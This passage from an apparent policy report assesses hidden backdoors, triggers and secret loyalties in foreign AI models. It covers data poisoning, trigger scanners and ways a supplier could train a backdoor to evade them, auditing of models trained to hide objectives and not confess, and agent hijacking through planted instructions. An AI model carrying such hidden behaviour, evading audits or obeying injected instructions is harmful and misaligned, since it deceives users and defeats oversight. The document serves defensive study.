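Two reports describe something similar happening to finished products. Both involve Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who publishes prompts that defeat safety rules. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reports that he planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. In a blog post, Banerjee instead describes an accident: Grok 4 was trained on so many of Pliny's posts on X that his name was enough to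 switch off its safety rules. Banerjee adds that there is no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public repositories. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the accident is the more cautious claim. If that account is right, published text can create a working trigger even when nobody intends it.

### Who can use a trigger

A trigger can be a word, but researchers have also used writing styles, sentence structures and pieces of text scattered across a conversation. *SilentCall* cites an experiment in which the triggers were news headlines about events after the model's training data ended, so nobody who tested the model before those events could have supplied them.

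*You Are the Trigger* mentions a backdoor that is switched on by fine-tuning. This would be a particular problem for a ministry that downloads a base model, tests it, and then trains it on its own files, because the tests would come before the backdoor was active. The ministry would need to repeat them on the fine-tuned model it planned to use.

Most triggers work like a password, in that anyone who learns one can use it, but they are often less exact. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger, or damaged versions of it, often set off the hidden behaviour, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words other than the trigger could produce the harmful answers.

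By contrast, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored triggers that merely resembled the real one, probably because the training data included harmful requests without the trigger, which the models learned to refuse. *SilentCall* describes agents that were trained on more poisoned examples than ordinary ones and misbehaved even without the trigger. A careful attacker can thus make a trigger more exact, but anyone who finds it in a log of the model's prompts can still use it.

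*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the nearest counterpart to Dual_EC's secret key, a theoretical design based on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The supplier adds this check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. If a few inconspicuous details of an application, such as the last digits of the amounts, form a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if nobody can forge signatures, no one without the key can find, in a practical amount of time, an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's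 signed applications does not help to make a new one. The proof covers any classifier, but an expert who examines the weights might notice the check. Like Dual_EC's, this backdoor could therefore be visible to others but usable only by the key holder. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, they proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data, but in those networks anyone who sees one altered input can copy the method. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models, but the language models in the experiments described here had ordinary triggers and no secret key.

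### Why random testing misses rare behaviour

A buyer's most obvious test is to give the model many varied prompts and read the answers. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears on 1 input in 10,000. One random test misses it with a probability of 0.9999, and 3,000 tests all miss it with a probability of

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The buyer therefore has a 74 percent chance of finding nothing. With 30,000 tests, the chance falls to 5 percent.

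| How often the behaviour appears | Missed by 3,000 tests | Missed by 30,000 tests | Missed by 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 5% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 74% | 5% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

As a rule of thumb, if a trigger appears once in 10,000 inputs, a buyer needs three times that many tests, or 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of catching the behaviour. This assumes that the model always misbehaves when it meets the trigger and that the tester always notices. If the model misbehaves only seven times in ten, 30,000 tests have a 12 percent chance of missing the behaviour. If the tester also recognises only half of the bad answers, as could easily happen with subtly insecure code, that chance rises to 35 percent.

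Random testing is an impractical way to find a secret phrase. Three words from a list of 10,000 can form a trillion different phrases, so the buyer would need about three trillion random tests, which would take 95 years at a thousand tests a second.

The attacker has a problem too, because a trigger that is rare in tests is also rare in use. The paper by Banerjee and Aarne opens with a fictional coding model that adds security flaws whenever it recognises American software. In the blog post, Banerjee doubts that this would go unnoticed, since so many American programs would trigger it during testing. A backdoor triggered by an obscure variable name is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the name. It would suit an intelligence service that had already broken into a particular organisation and could add the name to that organisation's files.

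Scale can also help the attacker, because the more widely a government uses a model, the rarer the trigger can be. If a model answered a million requests a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about 100 times a day, even if 3,000 tests had found nothing.

### Recovering triggers from the weights

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that searches for the trigger without guessing at random. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models turn out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in three steps:

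1. It prompts the model with the marks that normally separate the turns of a chat. The model often responds with fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger.
2. It picks out suspicious strings that recur in these fragments.
3. It measures how each string affects the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer much more predictable. The strings with the strongest effects go to the top of a list for the tester.

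The scanner can work with an approximate trigger. If half of a trigger phrase also sets off the backdoor, the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase.

The tests used models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, missing 12 percent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise none about one time in 18.

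Backdoors without a fixed response were harder for the scanner to detect. When the trigger made a model write insecure code, which differs from one request to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, so a ministry that uses a hosted model cannot run it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a larger defence.

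An intelligence service could read the same publication and design its backdoor to pass the scan. It might train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, or use a topic or situation with no fixed wording as the trigger. Crypto AG's owners did much the same when they required ciphers that passed the usual statistical tests. Nobody has published results for the scanner against a well-funded supplier that knows how it works.

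Newer methods look for the general area of a trigger instead of the exact words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), one test model's trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. On a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, it ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of the suggested prompts set off either backdoor, so a tester would have known where to look but would still have had to find the trigger to prove that the model had a backdoor.

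### Audits for hidden objectives

A trigger scanner cannot help much if the model has a general aim and no trigger phrase. Researchers test ways of finding such aims with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to discover it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

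A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run, which counted as a success if any guess was correct.

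| What the auditor could use, or which models it examined | Runs that found the behaviour | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Models that were easiest to audit, average over all tools | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Models that were hardest to audit, average over all tools | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The best tool wrote many different opening texts and let the model continue them without the usual chat format. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a chat. This tool exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor rarely found this behaviour by chatting, but with this tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might expose a supplier's model that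 treated one ministry's staff differently.

Tools that examined the model's internal calculations did worse than the best methods that used only its output. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models and slightly lowered it on the hardest. Having the weights may therefore help a buyer less than one would expect.

The difference between the easiest and hardest models to audit came from their training. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, while the hardest had learned it from sample conversations and were then penalised for confessing. A state that wanted to hide an objective would presumably use the second method. But Sheshadri and colleagues used a small auditor model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the figures also don't show how often the auditor would accuse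 a clean model.

### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three ways in which an attacker could turn a model against its users. The mildest is a systematic political bias, which is consistent enough for testers to find by asking many political questions. A basic backdoor is harder to find because it activates only when triggered. In a "sophisticated secret loyalty", the model schemes on its own to advance the attacker's interests in many different situations, without a specific trigger.

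Nobody has demonstrated a loyalty of this last kind. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for somebody else, but that models may soon acquire them. Banerjee adds that the danger depends on developers being able to reliably train a particular disposition into a model, and on outsiders finding it difficult to prove its presence. He considers both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. They are partly in tension, since a developer who can reliably train a disposition needs some way to check that the training worked.

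Some experiments use the term "secret loyalty" for something simpler. In *AuditBench*, the behaviour with this label is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In the IAPS classification, this is closer to a political bias, because the model does not plan or act for Russia.

The most direct experiment so far is in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician, whom they do not name. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged extreme action. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. This loyalty still activates only in a particular situation, so it lies between a basic backdoor and the scheming model that IAPS describes.

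The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the intended conversations at all three sizes, but in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user's situation was wrong and 1 percent where the politician was. This precision came from counterexamples in the training data. A version trained without them misbehaved in 22 percent of the wrong situations and for 19 percent of the wrong politicians. The loyalty needed about 60,000 training examples, while a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000.

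Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models without looking at their weights. Across seven models and 3,150 answers, auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never uncovered the loyalty, even when told what kind of situation activated it. Auditors who knew the politician's name succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts with any one method. An automated auditing program did no better at telling the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it knew both the politician and the situation.

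Part of the reason is that the loyalty was fragile. Even when the auditing program had all the relevant information, the three main models showed the behaviour in only 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with them. Three other models, whose training data contained more ordinary conversations, almost never did. A behaviour that seldom appears outside conversations like those in its training data is hard to find but also less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a well-funded attacker with better data could probably make it more reliable.

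An auditor could test every plausible combination of beneficiary and situation, but with 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 100,000 conversations. A government that buys a foreign model would naturally suspect the supplier's own state first, and testing for that beneficiary alone would take 1,000. The government would still have to guess the situations and recognise the behaviour when it appeared.

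Reading the training data was the most effective defence. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and asked it to rate how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which was still enough to justify an investigation. Better-disguised data can defeat this check. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer attack, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

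A buyer of a foreign model can read the training data only if the supplier hands it over. A supplier that had planted a hidden loyalty in the model could leave out the poisoned examples, and the buyer would have to repeat the training to prove that anything was missing.

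## 2025–2026: Which foreign models states use, and what tests of them have found

A government that cannot see a model's training data has to judge the model partly by who made it. Crypto AG's customers believed they were buying from a neutral country, but few buyers of AI models could believe that today, because the leading suppliers are openly American or Chinese.

The United States and China largely keep each other's models out of their own government agencies. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes bans on Chinese models at the Pentagon and some other agencies. It also says that China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service in the country and has approved none of the leading American models. Crypto AG likewise never sold to its owners' main adversaries. However, a foreign model can still reach a government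 indirectly, through the private companies that write the government's software. According to Booz Allen, several widely used programming tools already offer Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Chinese models spread quickly in 2025. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for NIST, the institute that published Dual_EC. Booz Allen attributes the spread of Chinese models mainly to their price. CAISI disputes that they are cheaper. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model for 35 percent less, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

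### A national model on a foreign base

The closest counterpart to Crypto AG's Swiss label is a national or "sovereign" model that carries one country's name but is built on another country's base model. A well-documented case is Singapore's SEA-LION, which AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, makes by adapting existing models to the languages of Southeast Asia. SEA-LION is one of two national language models in a programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

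In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained this base model on 36 trillion tokens of text, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), and the collaboration added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages. The regional text was therefore a small fraction of the original training:

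100 billion ÷ 36,000 billion ≈ 0.28 percent.

Anything hidden in Qwen3-32B would have had to survive this further training, but Alibaba's engineers helped with the training too. AI Singapore evaluated the new model. It ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights in a test of Southeast Asian languages, but that test would not reveal a hidden trigger.

Singapore was open about building Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 on Alibaba's Qwen. The model's name includes Qwen, and Alibaba Cloud advertised the connection in *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*. The government's description, IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, says that SEA-LION builds on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Qwen, "inheriting their strengths". Singapore's public-sector teams have also worked openly with Llama, in a programme described in EDB's *Meta boosts AI innovation in Singapore with Llama Demo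 Day*.

GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants built on four foundation models, including Meta's Llama and the Swiss model Apertus, although TechNode's headline suggests that SEA-LION has stopped using Meta's models. Users can put the same request to versions with American, Chinese and Swiss bases and look more closely where the answers differ, a check that Crypto AG's customers seldom had.

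The disclosure may not reach everyone who uses the model. If another developer adapts Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 and renames it, an official in a third country might know only the new name, even if neither Singapore nor Alibaba deceived anyone.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

A buyer who knows the supplier's nationality knows whom to suspect, but not whether the model is safe. The best-known test of a marketed model for hidden discrimination is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security software company, gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied the phrase describing the client, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

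CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, so any filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. Another AI model graded how vulnerable each program was to attack. A human checked 85 of the programs and found that the grader was 91 percent accurate at recognising vulnerable code.

Without any such phrase, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent with the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, although it is 43 percent. A Tibetan client who found a flaw could not assume that the word "Tibet" had caused it, because about seven in ten of the vulnerable programs would have been vulnerable without the phrase.

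The statistical evidence is weaker than the total of 30,250 prompts suggests, because each phrase appeared in only 250 of them. A rate of 27.2 percent therefore means 68 vulnerable programs, where the baseline rate would give 47 or 48. If the answers are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. That is fairly convincing for one comparison, but with 120 comparisons, three or four such differences should appear even if none of the phrases has any effect.

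CrowdStrike says several phrases had statistically significant effects. The ones it names mention Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China). Chance is unlikely to explain why these were the subjects the testers expected. But CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for most of the phrases, so nobody else can check how consistent the pattern is.

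When CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group, the model wrote a working application with user accounts and an administrator's page but no login check, so anyone could open the page and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a similar website for a football fan club, the flaws were much milder.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often produced a detailed plan in its reasoning, the working text it generates before its answer, and then declined in a single sentence. Western models almost always wrote the code. But CrowdStrike did not publish how vulnerable the Western models' code became when prompts included the political phrases, so its report does not show whether the change in code quality was specific to DeepSeek.

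### An attempt to repeat the result

Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, could not reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted by a team member under the name gersonkroiz, describes several tests using two of CrowdStrike's political phrases and a neutral one. In the first, R1 completed 20 tasks five times with each phrase, and an AI model graded the code. The team then tried simpler yes-or-no grading. It also ran 282 samples from a security benchmark that CrowdStrike had helped to create, and checked the code with a conventional program. The political phrases made no noticeable difference in any of these tests.

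This failure doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. The first test had only 100 answers for each phrase, so it would have missed an increase from 19 to 27.2 percent about seven times in ten. The team's grader also judged 85 percent of the code vulnerable without a political phrase, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

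The team also had trouble getting R1 to refuse. In one set of programming problems, R1 began refusing only after the prompt linked the client to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The effect on R1's code is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and both its size and the refusal rate seem to depend heavily on how the task is worded.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen used almost the same instructions as CrowdStrike, but on newer models and with the American government as the client. It tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

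When testers wrote in the prompt that the code was for an American federal agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code was 130 percent higher than with a neutral prompt. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 percent, Kimi's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Qwen3-Coder's result is worrying because the American government is an obvious target for Chinese intelligence and such a phrase would come up in ordinary work.

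The samples behind these findings are small. The report gives a total of more than 2,800 trials, while Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389, of which only 1,016 received a vulnerability score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 client descriptions, that would be seven or eight scored programs per combination. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no margins of error, and a change of 5 percent could easily be noise.

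A more serious gap is that the published charts compare only the neutral prompt with the American one, although the client descriptions also include a central government agency of the People's Republic of China. If Qwen3-Coder's code became just as vulnerable for that client, the model would not be discriminating against Americans and might simply write worse code whenever the instructions mention a government.

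Booz Allen tested refusals more carefully, using matching requests about China and Russia, such as one for a tool to detect Chinese hackers in American infrastructure and another for a tool to detect Russian ones. According to the appendix, every Chinese model helped with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". That can't be right, because the highest average refusal rate in Booz Allen's own chart is 80 percent. The contrast with Russia still suggests that the models were reacting to China and not just to military or police work.

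Booz Allen writes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and that the models did not put backdoors into the code. It was less careful in the headline of its press release, Booz Allen (2026), where it wrote that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code". Obfuscating usually means hiding something on purpose. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it works for the American government, recommends that the government ban Chinese models, and promotes its own tools for testing them.

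### The American government's tests

CAISI mostly tested whether outsiders can make a model act against its user. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. The September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running leading American models, and in simulations the DeepSeek agents sent out users' login details. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety rules, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

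Such weaknesses are a serious risk for a ministry, but they would give China no exclusive access, because anybody who can send the ministry an email can exploit them. They also don't seem to be a constant feature of Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model. It held out longer against attacks designed for it than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models, which the testers ran with their makers' extra safeguards on. The improvement fits immature engineering at DeepSeek better than a Chinese policy of exporting models that are easy to hijack.

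CAISI also measured political slant and found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) similarly found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked in Chinese. A buyer who tests a model in only one language could therefore miss much of its slant.

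The American government is hardly a neutral tester. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published a favourable security result for GLM-5.2, which makes its less favourable findings more credible.

Other governments have few independent results to use instead. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government. Britain's AI Security Institute did not publish a separate assessment of a Chinese model until 2026, when it and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. That assessment covered the model's hacking ability, not whether it would secretly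 work against its user. The stated scope of the GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't include a search for hidden triggers either.

### Does worse code show intent?

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which might then have affected the code it wrote. Some newspapers and websites drew stronger conclusions than CrowdStrike did. In *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, for example, VentureBeat treated the numbers as evidence of how the model "is designed".

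Researchers have observed a similar side effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code consistently had this effect on only two of twelve open models, one from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. They seemed normal until the instructions mentioned programming, and then gave harmful answers more often, although nobody had chosen programming as a trigger. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT models as well as in DeepSeek-V3.1.

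These experiments show that a trigger can arise by accident. However, the researchers trained models on bad code and found bad behaviour elsewhere, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse, that political training makes code worse. A direct test would be to give one copy of a model censorship training, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the code they write for the same clients.

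A partly suppressed refusal may be a simpler explanation for the errors. Booz Allen recorded MiniMax's reasoning on a request for air-defence software. The reasoning included a rule against military assistance and the option of refusing, but the model then wrote the code, with more errors than usual. The rule covered all military work, so a similar conflict could affect a model from any country if its developers had trained it to avoid the subject.

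CrowdStrike's results would also be odd for an intelligence operation. Industrial control systems in Tibet are mostly part of China's own infrastructure, which a Chinese service would have no obvious reason to weaken. A model that refuses almost half of the requests from one group, and sometimes explains why in its reasoning, also draws attention. Backdoors that researchers have planted in laboratory models were much more precise. The Uyghur website and Qwen3-Coder's code for the American government fit a hostile purpose better. Booz Allen's result would be stronger evidence if others could repeat it and found no such change for a Chinese agency.

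No comparable test has shown how American models treat clients whom Washington dislikes. Booz Allen tested one American model, which wrote safer code for the American government than for a neutral client. A foreign ministry could reasonably ask whether it would get equally safe code, although this result is no better evidence of intent than the results for Chinese models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that American models also refuse requests about political activity more often when the requests concern China, so a model's sensitivity to Chinese subjects is not enough to show that Beijing ordered it. Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) discusses the CrowdStrike result alongside the bias of an American model, Elon Musk's Grok.

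The political slant of Chinese models is too open to count as a backdoor, because the Chinese state requires it in published regulations and testers can measure it. Even so, a foreign ministry that uses such a model to summarise the news from Taiwan may well get a distorted picture.

None of these tests or reports confirms that a state deliberately planted a backdoor in a model it exported. CIS's *DeepSeek*, an article by an American security organisation, makes the most direct claim, citing "what appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor" in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers under Chinese government control. The passage concerns the data DeepSeek's service collects from users and does not show that anyone hid anything in the weights. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor Booz Allen's includes a reply from the companies whose models were tested.

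Crypto AG's owners needed a mathematician of Widman's ability to design deliberate weaknesses that could pass for mistakes. A model's developer would have less to explain, because models often make mistakes that nobody intended. If 19 percent of a model's programs are vulnerable without a backdoor, one more vulnerable program doesn't prove that there is one, and the developer can truthfully say that nobody knows exactly why the model wrote it.

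A supplier might also discover an accidental weakness after release and decide not to fix it, perhaps because an intelligence service asked. The model would behave just as if the supplier had never noticed, so outsiders could tell the difference only from the company's internal records. In Crypto AG's case, such records took fifty years to become public.

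## 2025–2026: What a supplier can learn or change once its model is in use abroad

An intelligence service that knew about a weakness in an exported model would still need a way to exploit it. This was easy with Crypto AG's machines, because embassies and armies broadcast their ciphertext and the NSA only had to record it.

What the supplier receives depends on who runs the computers that host the AI model and whether the model can reach a network, because a ministry doesn't normally send its questions to a model by open radio.

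| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on isolated computers | Agent with network tools, on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the supplier | Every prompt and uploaded file | Nothing | Only what the agent sends out |
| Can the supplier change the model? | Yes, at any time | No | No, unless the user installs an update |
| What the user can inspect | The answers | The answers and the weights | The answers, the weights and a log of connections |

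### Hosted models and the law

Prompts to a hosted model are encrypted while they cross the internet, so someone tapping the cable learns little. The operator's computers then decrypt them, because the model normally needs readable text to produce an answer. Crypto AG's owners eavesdropped on messages between other people, whereas a ministry using a hosted model sends its text directly to the operator. A backdoor would therefore add little to what the operator could already read.

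Operators differ in how long they keep customers' text. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. A ministry that sent 10,000 prompts a day would have about 300,000 on the company's servers at any time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company needed the data to study and stop jailbreaks, methods of getting around a model's safeguards.

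American law gives the government two main ways to obtain such data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, investigators with a warrant or another valid order can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the server is abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which is meant for intelligence work, lets the government make communications providers help it target foreigners outside the United States, and foreign officials are obvious targets. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. FISA defines providers so broadly that Section 702 probably covers companies that host AI models, though no published ruling appears to settle this.

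Chinese law is less specific. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. China's foreign ministry has said that the government does not ask companies to hand over data located abroad in breach of local law. That assurance does not cover data on servers in China, and DeepSeek said in its privacy policy of early 2025 that it stored users' information there.

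The American and Chinese systems differ most in what a company can do if it objects. Microsoft fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court, until the CLOUD Act settled the question in the government's favour. A Chinese company has no independent court to turn to. But this difference gives less protection to a foreign government ministry than to an American citizen, because Section 702 requires no individual warrant for foreigners abroad. Both governments can keep their requests secret from the customer.

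Some information may reach the U.S. government without a legal order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify the government when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to inform the U.S. government of any malicious activity", according to Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*. Neither promise commits Anthropic to sharing customers' ordinary prompts, but if a foreign military used the model to look for weaknesses in another country's networks, Anthropic could report that activity.

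A contract can limit what the operator keeps and forbid it from training new models on the customer's text. If the operator deletes each prompt after answering it, it will have none to hand over if it later receives an order for stored data. But a contract can't override a legal duty, and the supplier may change its terms with the next model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Hosting the model in the customer's own region often changes less than the customer expects. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that American authorities can demand data that Microsoft and Amazon store in the United Kingdom. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never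 go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

Control of the server therefore matters more than its location. With open weights, a company other than the developer can run the model. If a British ministry ran DeepSeek's weights on Amazon's servers in London, DeepSeek would receive nothing, but American authorities could demand the prompts from Amazon. To keep the prompts from both the Chinese and American governments, the ministry would have to run the model itself or hire a company that neither government could compel to hand them over.

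The operator can also change a hosted model while customers are using it. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable 5 and blocks dangerous ones. It applied the classifier to all users and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked requests. The company said it would tell users whenever this happened. A less honest operator could secretly redirect one customer's requests, then undo the change before anybody investigated.

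A ministry could send the same test questions every week and compare the answers, but this would reveal only large changes, because a model's answers often vary from one attempt to the next and legitimate updates change them too.

### What a model can do on an isolated computer

When an open-weight model is installed on an isolated computer, its supplier doesn't know what officials ask it, whether they have fine-tuned it, or even whether they use it. Hidden behaviour could benefit the supplier only through what officials do with the model's answers.

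Insecure code would help the supplier only if the ministry ran it somewhere the supplier could reach. A flaw in a public website might be useful, while the same flaw in an isolated payroll system would probably not be. The supplier would also have to find out which website contained the flaw, and other intruders might find it first.

A supplier can skew a model's judgements without any access to the ministry's computers. Suppose a company bids for 500 government contracts a year, normally wins 100, and loses another 25 by less than two points out of a hundred. If the ministry's model has a hidden preference that shifts each comparison two points in the company's favour, the company wins those 25 as well.

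Many governments publish their contract awards, so the supplier could see the total rise from 100 to 125 without receiving anything from the isolated computer, but so could an auditor. If the company's chance of winning each contract were still one in five, it would win 125 or more in fewer than one year in 200. The auditor would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as better or cheaper bids.

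The supplier also has to decide in advance what the hidden behaviour should achieve. A weak cipher exposes whatever its user later encrypts, so the NSA could use Iran's machines to follow the 1979 hostage crisis even though nobody had designed them with that crisis in mind. But if a supplier trains a model to favour one company and a border dispute breaks out a year later, the supplier can't adapt the copies that ministries have already downloaded.

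### Agents and their logs

An agent that can browse the web, send email or run other programs can also leak information. In CAISI's simulations, instructions from outsiders got DeepSeek agents to send out users' login details. A behaviour hidden in the model could in principle cause the same kind of leak without outside instructions.

But the agent has to send the information over the ministry's network, where administrators can record each connection and block unapproved ones. Crypto AG's customers had no record of who was listening. Using the agent this way is more like using the master password in Juniper's firewalls, which left a log entry.

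The log is useful only if somebody can tell necessary connections from suspicious ones. An agent that makes 2,000 connections a day makes about 60,000 a month, far more than a person can check. If its task requires only ten known addresses, administrators can block everything else. An agent that does research on the open web can't work under such a rule, but the ministry can keep it away from confidential files.

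### Repairs, recalls and updates

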